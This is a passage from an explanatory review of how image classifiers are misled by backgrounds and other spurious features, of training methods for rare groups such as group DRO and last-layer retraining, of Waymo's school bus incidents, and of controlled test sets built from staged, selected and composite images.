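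In the supplement to the 2026 version of *Concept Regions Matter*, people rated how well the editing had preserved the objects at 4.86 out of 5, which suggests that it did them little damage. However, the new backgrounds were stranger than most of those in CounterAnimal. Backgrounds probably still mislead CLIP models considerably, but the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal probably also reflects differences in pose, size and viewpoint. For a bird survey, an unfamiliar pose matters as much as an unfamiliar background, because either can lead the model to misidentify the bird.

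### Tests that newer models have outgrown

Larger collections have also changed which images are unfamiliar to models. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness, adds blur, noise, fog and similar effects to ImageNet photographs. These effects were new to models trained on clean ImageNet images, but the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found examples of such effects in LAION-400M. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has already trained on these effects, so a high score doesn't show that it could cope with new ones. The same applies to some tests based on artistic styles.

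Li and colleagues made a replacement test set with six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One covers parts of the photograph with small pictures, like stickers, and another rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models choose among 16 broad classes, including "bird". A large network pretrained on LAION-2B scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs but 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the photographs with stickers.

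Training this network on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions raised its accuracy on new images to 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% with stickers. The pictures had therefore contained enough information for it to do better. The network had lacked experience with the distortions, and its size and earlier training on billions of images had not made up for that.

However, the best model did at least as well as the best of nineteen volunteers, who looked at each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and picked a class. The model was far ahead on three of the distortions, including the stickers, and about equal on the other three. This is good evidence that large models can classify some kinds of image they have never seen. But LAION-C has no species classes and, like ImageNet-C, leaves the setting of each photograph unchanged.

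### Animals on backgrounds they never appeared with

Researchers can be certain that a combination is new only if they control the training images. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated scenes that placed one or two animals, from 32 kinds, against one of ten backgrounds. Their models trained on 11,520 images with certain pairings of animal and background. The models were then tested on naming the contents of 32,000 images with other pairings, such as a penguin in a desert when every penguin in training had been in snow.

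Models trained from scratch were almost 100% accurate on the familiar pairings. On the new ones, two of the three scored almost zero and the third scored 7.9%. The scoring was strict, because a model had to identify both animals and the background, but under the same rule the models scored between 96% and almost 100% on a version of the test with new pairs of animals. They could combine two familiar animals that stood apart, but could not separate an animal from the scene around it.

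Accuracy on the new pairings rose when the models started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and rose further with DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which were pretrained on much larger datasets. Brady and colleagues conclude that training on more data can make up for a network having no built-in way to separate the parts of a scene.

The experiment doesn't show how the extra data helps. Web collections contain animals in many different places, so the large pretrained networks may have already trained on some of the "new" pairings. They may also have learned more generally that animals and backgrounds vary independently. Only this general learning would help with a pairing that no collection contains.

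The same experiments suggest a way to use less data. Brady and colleagues trained a second network to generate an image from separate internal descriptions of its animals and background. Shuffling these descriptions produced images of animals on backgrounds they had never appeared with, and the recognition model then trained on these images. This significantly raised accuracy on the new pairings without additional data, but so far only in simple artificial scenes.

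### Larger networks and where they look

Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, tested the effect of network size on real photographs of eight kinds of animal. The settings in training and testing did not overlap. Giraffes, for instance, appeared with trees, people and dirt in training, but with walls and rocks in testing. The researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each of two versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Going from 21 million parameters to 1.1 billion raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 90.6%, and accuracy on the hardest animal from 63.2% to 75.9%.

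The larger network does better even though it may direct less of its attention to the animal. In DINOv3, a newer version, the smallest network tested directed 76.7% of its final-layer attention to the box around the bird in Waterbirds pictures, while the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, directed 57.7% there. Larger networks apparently extract more useful information from each part of an image, and this outweighs their wider attention.

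Rammohan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both by letting a small network choose where to crop and a large one interpret the crops. On a test with dogs on misleading backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Among the eight kinds of animal, it lowered accuracy on the hardest from 75.9% to 70.8%. Forcing a strong model to ignore the surroundings can therefore do more harm than good, as cropping can for camera traps.

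OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, averaged 90.4% without additional training on these animals. That was almost the same as the large DINOv2 network, but OpenCLIP correctly identified the hardest animal only 58.8% of the time, 17 points less than DINOv2. Comparing only their averages would miss this difference.

### Newer vision-language models

CLIP only matches images with text. Most newer vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, and they have far more general knowledge. This might help with an unusual animal, since a model can learn from text that a thrush can land on water. It can also cause errors if the model relies on that knowledge instead of the picture.

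*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test of the second possibility, using edited images such as a bird with three legs or a dog with five. Leading models of the time often gave the usual number of legs. Across seven kinds of image, including animals, logos and board games, they counted correctly only 17% of the time. A three-legged bird is close to an impossible input, so this result is little guide to errors on a survey. But the same tendency to give the usual answer could lead a model to call any bird on a pond a duck.

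*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses questions that are closer to ordinary use. It starts from real questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly and keeps those where a misleading feature of the image seemed to be the cause, covering 124 kinds of misleading feature. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly, and training on artificial examples of such features raised accuracy to 78.4%. As with CounterAnimal, the low scores partly reflect the choice of questions. The improvement after training is more informative, because it shows that the models could often detect the relevant features but gave too much weight to others.

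Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so neither 17% nor 37% is a fair estimate of how they would do. Their general ability is not enough to predict their results on the thrush, since the large DINOv2 network and OpenCLIP had almost the same average but very different results on the hardest animal. An ecologist considering one of the newest models could show it photographs of the same landbird species on land and on water, matched as far as possible for size, pose and light, and compare its accuracy on the two.

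## Changing the training data or the training method to cover rare cases

A developer whose model misidentifies landbirds on water can collect more photographs of them, but such scenes are rare and seldom photographed. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make better use of the few examples already in a dataset. Their methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand. Some require a group label for every training image, which records the background as well as the type of bird, while others require these labels for only a small set of images.

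### Balancing groups and classes

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to balance a dataset. Subsetting discards images from the larger classes until all classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps every image but draws more often from the smaller classes. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller classes, which on average has the same effect as upsampling. A developer with group labels can balance groups in the same ways.

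If training samples the four Waterbirds groups equally often, it uses each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 62 times as often as each of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, and the background no longer predicts the label. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups this way, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, and average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%. But on a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the same method lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training concentrated on the rare group and neglected the others.

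Balancing the classes is easier because it needs only the ordinary labels, but it doesn't remove the shortcut. About 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds would still be on their matching backgrounds. In the original training set, a model that relied only on the background would give "waterbird" a probability of 85.2% when the background was water. With balanced classes, that rises to 95%, so the background becomes stronger evidence for the wrong label when a thrush is on a pond. For waterbirds on land, the probability of the wrong label falls slightly, from 98.4% to 95%.

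In the experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it discards about 70% of the landbirds and leaves only about 56 of the 184 on water. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell during training on two other datasets with more uneven classes, one of celebrity photographs and one of online comments, until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers think the network overfitted the few rare examples it was repeatedly trained on. They got better results on Waterbirds and the online comments by discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one.

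The balancing method also affects whether a larger model helps. Pham and colleagues concluded that larger networks do no harm to rare groups. In a poster on their own study, LaBonte and colleagues call that conclusion too pessimistic. They found that going from 3 million to more than 100 million parameters could greatly improve worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable form of class balancing. With an unsuitable form, the accuracy of large models on the online comments collapsed. The best form differs between datasets, so a developer needs at least some test images with group labels to choose it.

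### Training against the worst group

Balancing fixes the weight of each group before training starts. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, changes the weights during training so that whichever group has the highest loss counts for more. Its objective is to find the model weights θ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

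Here the sum runs over the n_g training images in group g. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues use gives each of the m groups a weight q_g, which starts at 1/m. At each step it draws an image from one group, calculates the loss ℓ on it, and makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), after which all the q's are divided by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ

The constants η_q and η_θ set the size of the updates, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each model weight. Suppose all four Waterbirds groups have a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the next image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.305 before the division and 0.289 after it, while the other three fall to 0.237. If the network keeps getting waterbirds on land wrong, their weight keeps growing. An earlier algorithm used only the worst group at each step, which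 made training less stable.

Fixed weights can't always replace this procedure. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights leads to the best worst-case solution if the loss is convex, which roughly means that its graph is a single bowl. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex, and they give a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to that solution.

Group DRO has little effect on a network large enough to fit every training image. Once the loss on every image is close to zero, the largest group loss is close to zero too, so the objective cannot distinguish a network that recognises waterbirds on land from one that has memorised 56 pictures of them. To avoid this, Sagawa and colleagues used strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual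 strength, and another was to stop training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images:

| Training | Minimising average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, trained until it fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the images | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty kept the networks from fitting every training image. The network trained on average loss made its errors mostly in the rare groups, while the group DRO network still correctly classified at least 97.5% of the training images in every group.

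Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. The drop was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This gives small groups more weight in training, because the added term is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,498. Combined with the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. A larger C improved accuracy on the small groups but reduced it on the large ones.

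Their best group DRO network reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, but its average error, with groups weighted as in the training data, was 6.5%, compared with 3.0% for ordinary training. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often birds appear on the unexpected background. The two networks would make equally many mistakes when about one bird in five was on a mismatched background. This estimate uses the ordinary network's error rate for each group and assumes for simplicity that group DRO is wrong 6.5% of the time in every group. If mismatches were rarer, group DRO would make more mistakes in total, though an ecologist studying thrushes on flooded fields might still prefer it.

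### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs group labels only for a small extra set. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of them. DFR trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then replaces only the last layer and trains the new one on the small set, which has equally many images from each group. This last step amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so it takes only minutes.

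For example, suppose a positive score means "landbird", a thrush contributes +2, and the pond behind it contributes −3. The total is −1, so the classifier predicts "waterbird". In the balanced set, water is no longer evidence for either label, so the new layer might reduce the pond's contribution to −0.5. The total becomes +1.5, although the features have not changed. The example is simplified, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's scores on Waterbirds were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

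They also tested directly whether the features describe the bird. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Birds on matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
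| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never trained on a landbird on water, but on images without a background, it told the two kinds of bird apart almost as well as the first network. It had learned what it needed about the birds but relied too much on the background. This helps developers, because correcting a few weights takes far less data than teaching a network to recognise birds.

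Removing backgrounds from the training images works less well. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on grey test images but 75.2% on the worst group of ordinary images. It had learned neither to rely on water nor to ignore it.

All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, so some of their knowledge of birds probably came from there. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this pretraining, using images with a simple part and a harder part, such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. They could usually recover the harder part from the network's features, even when the network had relied entirely on the digit. They had less success when the digit matched the label in every training image and the other part was as hard to recognize as the cars and trucks.

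Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained model remains susceptible to shortcuts. This may be because some features combine the object and its surroundings. If a feature responds to a bird shape with ripples around it, a new last layer can change that feature's weight but cannot separate the bird from the water.

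### Using the model's own mistakes

A developer may know that a dataset contains rare groups without knowing which images belong to them. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes to find these images. The developer first trains a model in the ordinary way, with enough regularisation to keep it from fitting every training image, and collects the images it misclassifies. A second model then trains on all the images, with the misclassified ones counting λ times as much as the rest.

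On Waterbirds, a first model that used only the background would get the 240 mismatched birds wrong. Counting each of these 19 times when training the second model would give them a total weight of 4,560, about equal to that of the 4,555 matched birds. The background would then be right only about half the time by weight, so the second model would have to use the bird. The developer wouldn't need to label any backgrounds in the training set.

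In practice, if the first model trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and makes no mistakes for the method to collect. The model may also misclassify some images because their labels are wrong, and the method then gives those labels extra weight.

It also isn't always safe to assume that an early model fails on rare groups. LaBonte and colleagues point to the datasets on which worst-group accuracy fell during training. On those datasets, an early model may do better on the rare groups than a later one, so its mistakes are a poorer guide to which images are rare.

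The developer still has to choose λ and when to stop training the first model. Researchers usually do this with a smaller validation set that has group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the leading methods all relied on validation images with many examples of the rare groups. A method described as working "without group labels" therefore usually lacks them only on the training images. A developer who has never thought of thrushes on water would not have such a validation set.

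### When no training image shows the rare group

These methods can't give more weight to a rare case that is missing from the training data. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this using a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird was on its matching background. They left the image networks of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, unchanged and trained only a final layer on these images. Worst-group accuracy was 24.5% for CLIP and 21.9% for SigLIP 2. With the usual 5% of mismatched birds in training, it was 61.6% and 67.4%.

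Their solution starts from the way these models represent a scene. The models turn each image into a vector, a long list of numbers. Zaazou and Thomas compared the vector of a composite image, v_ab, with the sum of the vectors of the object alone, v_a, and the background alone, v_b. The additivity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b)

A score of 1 means that the composite's vector points in exactly the same direction as the sum. The researchers averaged the score over 300,000 composites, made from everyday objects and random scenes:

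| Model | Average additivity score |
|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.90–0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.79–0.82 |
| Networks trained on ImageNet labels | 0.63–0.75 |
| Masked autoencoder, trained without labels | 0.71–0.73 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.64–0.66 |

These scores probably overstate how neatly the models separate an object from its background. Zaazou and Thomas note that the vectors of natural images lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated images would have fairly similar vectors. A useful comparison would therefore be the score for an object and background that are not in the composite.

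If the vectors do roughly add up, averaging can remove most of the background. Suppose someone cuts out a thrush and pastes it onto K random backgrounds. The thrush is the same in each picture, so its part of the vector stays in the average, while the differences between the backgrounds largely cancel:

average ≈ v_thrush + (1/K) Σ v_background

As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every species and so doesn't help identify the bird. The variance around that average falls as 1/K, so with 100 backgrounds the deviation from it is typically a tenth as large as with one.

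Zaazou and Thomas scale this average to length 1 and use it as an "anchor" for the thrush. They then paste the thrush onto new backgrounds and train the image network to give each of these pictures a vector that points in the same direction as the anchor. The loss for each picture is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its vector and the anchor. After this stage, the thrush should have nearly the same vector on a lawn and on a pond, and a developer can train a final layer on ordinary labelled photographs.

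To test whether the anchors matter, the researchers replaced them with two random vectors, one for landbirds and one for waterbirds. The network still scored 90.2% on the worst group of a test with similar pasted images, but worst-group accuracy on real photographs fell as low as 11.7%. The network had learned to ignore the pasted backgrounds, but without meaningful anchors it had lost much of what it had previously learned about the animals.

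Their control experiment is even more useful. It used the same composites and the same amount of computing, but trained the network in the ordinary way to label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

| Model and test | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, classifying from written names | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| With anchors, classifying from written names | 72.1% | 59.1% |
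| Unmodified, final layer trained with no mismatched birds | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Control, final layer trained with no mismatched birds | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| With anchors, final layer trained with no mismatched birds | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The unmodified models' score of roughly 51% and the results above 90% come from different kinds of test, so the difference isn't a fair measure of the method. In a like-for-like comparison, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2. The control, which trained on birds against random backgrounds, achieved about 70% of CLIP's gain and 78% of SigLIP 2's. The anchors added another 16 to 20 points.

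The result is also less surprising than it sounds. The final layer had no landbirds on water to learn from, but the image network had already trained on composite images made by pasting landbirds onto water. The birds and backgrounds came from the same collections as Waterbirds, so the composites looked much like the test images. When some mismatched birds were available, DFR did nearly as well as the anchors, scoring 91.3% with CLIP and 92.2% with SigLIP 2, against 92.1% and 93.2%.

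Tests on real photographs are more informative about how a model would classify a thrush on a pond. Zaazou and Thomas used two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal and report gains of more than ten points in worst-group accuracy. On one pair, the brambling and the bulbul, SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy rose from 36.3% to 56.7% when it classified from written names. It still got more than two in five images in that group wrong.

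The method doesn't need many cut-out objects. With only 50 birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, accuracy stayed within 3% of the result with about 5,000 birds. Using a rectangular box around each bird instead of an exact outline lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%, probably because the box includes some of the original background. Training on pasted vehicles raised worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks by about 30 points, even though none of the pasted vehicles were trucks.

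However, someone had to know that the network was using the background as a shortcut. Pasting a thrush onto a thousand scenes doesn't help if the model fails because floating thrushes are half submerged or photographed from above. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that the method works only when the misleading feature can be separated from the object, and that it makes the network worse at recognising backgrounds. This would make the network less useful to an ecologist who also wanted it to record habitat.

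### What tests with two classes leave out

Most of this evidence comes from a few simple test sets. Waterbirds has only two classes and two backgrounds, and the researchers knew before they started which background would mislead the model. A classifier that labels a thrush on a water background as a sparrow is counted as correct, since both are landbirds.

A real bird survey might have 1,000 species and 20 backgrounds, which makes 20,000 groups. Many would have one image or none, so a developer could not balance them or measure the accuracy of each. Group DRO would also have difficulty, because the group with the highest loss might be a single blurred or mislabelled photograph. In additional experiments, Sagawa and colleagues found that the method could still work when the groups were imperfectly specified, but they only tested up to 64 groups.

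Tuning makes the published results look better than a developer should expect. LaBonte and colleagues point out that earlier researchers got good results from upsampling after using group labels to tune the training settings extensively. With standard settings and long training, upsampling collapsed on the same datasets. A developer who can't measure worst-group accuracy wouldn't know which result they had.

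Methods of this type can still help when there are more than two classes. Rebalancing helped Miao and colleagues with long-tailed ducks, but they knew which species was rare.

### School buses in Austin

Developers can also record a rare case on purpose. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. After Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin, the school district worked with the company to collect data. Waymo said in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that the data covered "various light patterns and conditions". A planned session like this can provide many views of flashing lights and stop arms, which cars encounter only occasionally in ordinary driving.

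Waymo attributed the first incidents to a software change, rather than to a failure to recognise the buses' signals, which more images of buses would help correct. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then moved off too soon. Waymo's software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes concluded that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority.

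The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes one on January 12, in daylight and clear weather. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

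In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. This doesn't show that the cars failed to improve, because the faulty behaviour had lasted only about two months before the update, while the regulator had nearly a year afterwards in which to find incidents. The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

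It is therefore unclear whether the data collection helped. Waymo said at the time that it was reviewing what it had learned, but did not say it had trained a model on the recordings. More pictures of flashing lights would not by themselves correct software that recognises the bus and decides to drive on, or a person who gives the wrong answer. They might have helped on January 12 if the car sent its question because its perception model had low confidence about the lights. The investigators have not yet determined the cause of that incident, and the regulator is still investigating the causes of the others.

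## Making rare but plausible test images

Engineers can stage a recording of a school bus by having a driver park it with its lights flashing for as long as they need. They can't stage a wild thrush floating on a pond, so to test a model on that scene they have to find existing photographs or make artificial ones. Either way, the scene must be one that could really occur, and the picture should differ from an ordinary one only in the way they want to test. If the bird on the pond is also smaller and blurrier than the bird on the lawn, a wrong answer may be due to the size or blur rather than the water.

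### Staged and selected photographs

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 people to photograph household objects at home. They randomly assigned each photograph one of four kinds of room, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and a box on the phone's screen showed how the object should lie. A teapot was as likely to be in a bedroom as in a kitchen, so the room gave no clue to the object.

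The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers checked each one by hand and kept 50,000. In 23% of the photographs, workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. At the reported 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour, the wages came to roughly $24,000.

Six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of object. Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the unusual rooms, viewpoints and rotations. They report that one network's accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between the best and worst viewpoints, and 20 between the best and worst rotations. But they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging. With only about 40 photographs per room for each kind, a gap of more than 10 points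 between rooms could appear by chance alone.

Clutter explains part of the overall drop. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around each object and tested networks on the boxed area alone, which raised accuracy by around 20 to 30 points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Borji estimates that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Some photographs were also mislabelled, and some showed objects that people could hardly recognise.

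ObjectNet leaves out living things because workers can't pose them safely. An ecologist could float a museum specimen on a pond, but its stiff pose would also make the image differ from an ordinary photograph.

Selecting real photographs avoids that problem. To build the test set ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine and deleted those that a pair of ResNet-50 networks could recognise. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. Limiting how often each kind of mistake could appear reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 by hand.

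A different network, DenseNet-121, recognised only about 2% of the final images, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on ImageNet photographs of these classes. The failures therefore weren't specific to ResNet-50. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, classifiers labelled the animal a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel.

The 2% doesn't measure how often a network fails on dragonflies, because the filter had already removed 89% of the photographs. The selection also doesn't control for other differences between photographs. The alligator is both in water and partly submerged, and a photograph chosen because a model failed on it doesn't show which of these caused the failure. CounterAnimal, which sorts animal photographs by background, has the same weakness.

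### A controlled test with composite images

A composite image keeps the object the same while changing the background, but pasting also changes the picture in other ways. A thrush cut from a photograph of a lawn still has the lawn's lighting, and when pasted onto a pond it has no ripples or reflection. A study from November 2026 shows how to separate the effect of pasting from the effect of the background.

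Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, made test images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Li cut out 100 examples of each of eight kinds of object and took 100 crops of each of eight kinds of background. Li placed each cut-out once on every kind of background, always centred and at the same size, which made 8 × 8 × 100 = 6,400 composites. The classifiers had to choose among the eight kinds of object, so guessing would score 12.5%.

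Li tested 40 classifiers, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%. To split them into two similar halves, Li sorted them by accuracy, paired neighbours, and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair went into the selection half and which into the evaluation half. Li used the selection half to choose the test, then ran the test on the evaluation half.

The choice was of a "pairing", which gives each kind of object a different background, such as trucks on the sea and cats on grass. There are 8! = 40,320 pairings. For each object f and background b, Li calculated how much the background changed the selection half's accuracy:

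e(f, b) = average over the selection half of (accuracy for f on b − accuracy for f on plain grey)

The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest sum of these eight effects. Li then compared the evaluation half's accuracy on this pairing with its accuracy on 200 random pairings. All the pairings use the same cut-out objects and background crops and differ only in how they combine them, so a particularly difficult truck or a confusing patch of sea counts equally in every pairing.

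On composites made from 1,600 new photographs, average accuracy was 50.3% on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, a fall of 6.6 points. The 90% interval runs from 4.2 to 8.8 points. Li had decided beforehand to count the difficulty as carrying over to new classifiers and photographs only if the lower end was above 3 points. The falls for the separate objects, in percentage points, were very uneven:

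| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Fall, first photographs | Fall, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Horse | Snow | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Train | Tree | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Dog | Sky | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| Car | Clouds | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| Average | | 7.4 | 6.6 |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70% of the drop in accuracy on the new photographs. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of only 0.6. The study's evidence is therefore strong for those two combinations but weak for hard backgrounds in general.

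It also suggests that a hard combination isn't necessarily rare. In COCO, 2% of the photographs with a truck also show the sea, but 37% of those with an airplane also show a building. The classifiers were trained on other collections, so these shares only roughly indicate how common the combinations were in their training data. A terminal in the distance behind a parked airplane also looks quite different from a wall that fills the picture.

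### The paste-back check

To measure the effect of pasting alone, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and compared the result with the original photograph. Both images show the same scene, so any change in a classifier's answer comes from the cutting, resizing and blending. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on the 800 pasted-back images differed by more than eight from its number on the originals.

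On the new photographs, this excluded six of the 20 classifiers in the evaluation half, so the fall from 50.3% to 43.7% is an average over the other 14:

| Excluded classifier | Change in correct answers out of 800 | Fall on the hardest pairing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 Blur | −10 | 9.9 |
| Single-Path NAS | −9 | 9.5 |
| CaiT-XXS24 | +11 | 7.7 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | +15 | 6.0 |
| CoAtNeXt Nano | +16 | 5.4 |
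| PoolFormer-S24 | +17 | 8.4 |

Four of the six did better on the pasted-back images than on the originals, so pasting can make an object easier or harder to recognise. All six did worse on the hardest pairing. Including them would raise the average fall to 6.9 points, so excluding them did not produce the result.

The check counts only the net change, so the classifier LeViT-128S passed with a difference of one even though it lost ten correct answers and gained eleven. The check also can't detect problems that arise only on a new background, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right. The random pairings help with this because their objects are mismatched with their backgrounds in the same way.

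### Why the choice and the measurement need different images

Li also measured a fall of 7.4 points on the photographs used to choose the pairing, for the 18 classifiers that passed the check there. This is much weaker evidence than the 6.6-point fall on new photographs.

Suppose backgrounds made no difference and a classifier recognised half of all objects on any of them. With 100 images per combination, chance alone would typically move each of the 64 scores about five points up or down. A search through 40,320 pairings would pick out the combinations that happened to score low. The pairing it chose would look several points harder than average, but the difference would disappear on new photographs.

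Using different classifiers for the measurement doesn't solve this. If one of the trucks is blurred and happens to land on a confusing patch of sea, it is likely to mislead both halves. Li calculated a lower bound for the 7.4-point fall in two ways. The bound was 5.2 points when the calculation ignored the search, but allowing for the search reduced it to 1.3, below the limit of 3. In a simulation of the whole procedure, the bound that ignored the search was correct in only 41 of 240 runs.

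In a second experiment, Li chose a specific background image for each of the 800 objects, instead of a background for each kind of object. This lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the original photographs. Applying the same pairings to new photographs of the same kinds of object and background lowered it by only 2.8 points, so most of the original drop came from the individual pictures.

The hardest pairing did not change which classifiers looked best. On the new photographs, 79 pairs of classifiers had a clear leader across all the combinations, and the leader never fell clearly behind on the hardest pairing. The strongest classifiers also tended to lose the least accuracy. A developer who only wants to choose between two models could therefore use ordinary composites, but the hardest pairing helps show how badly the chosen model can fail.

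### Rendered objects

Rendering images from three-dimensional computer models gives the most exact control. A developer can turn a digital thrush by ten degrees, or move the sun, without changing the rest of the picture. *ObjectPose*, a dataset from *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), contains images of objects rotated around three axes against natural and grey backgrounds. In other images, only the background rotates, which helps separate the effect of the object's pose from that of the background's rotation.

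*Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of 3D models, includes a similar test. It shows each object from 12 random angles on a plain background and compares how often a classifier is right on a random view with how often it is right on at least one of the 12. The gap is large, and *Objaverse* attributes it to unusual orientations. Part of the gap comes from giving the classifier 12 chances to be right. A classifier with a 20% chance of being right on each view, regardless of angle, would be right at least once in 12 independent views 1 − 0.8¹² = 93% of the time.

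Random rotation also produces many views that no camera would record, such as a bus seen from directly below. For birds, the larger difficulty is building the 3D model. Wet feathers and the way a small bird disturbs the water are hard to render convincingly, and if a classifier fails on the image, the developer can't tell whether the scene or the rendering caused the failure.

### Edited and generated images

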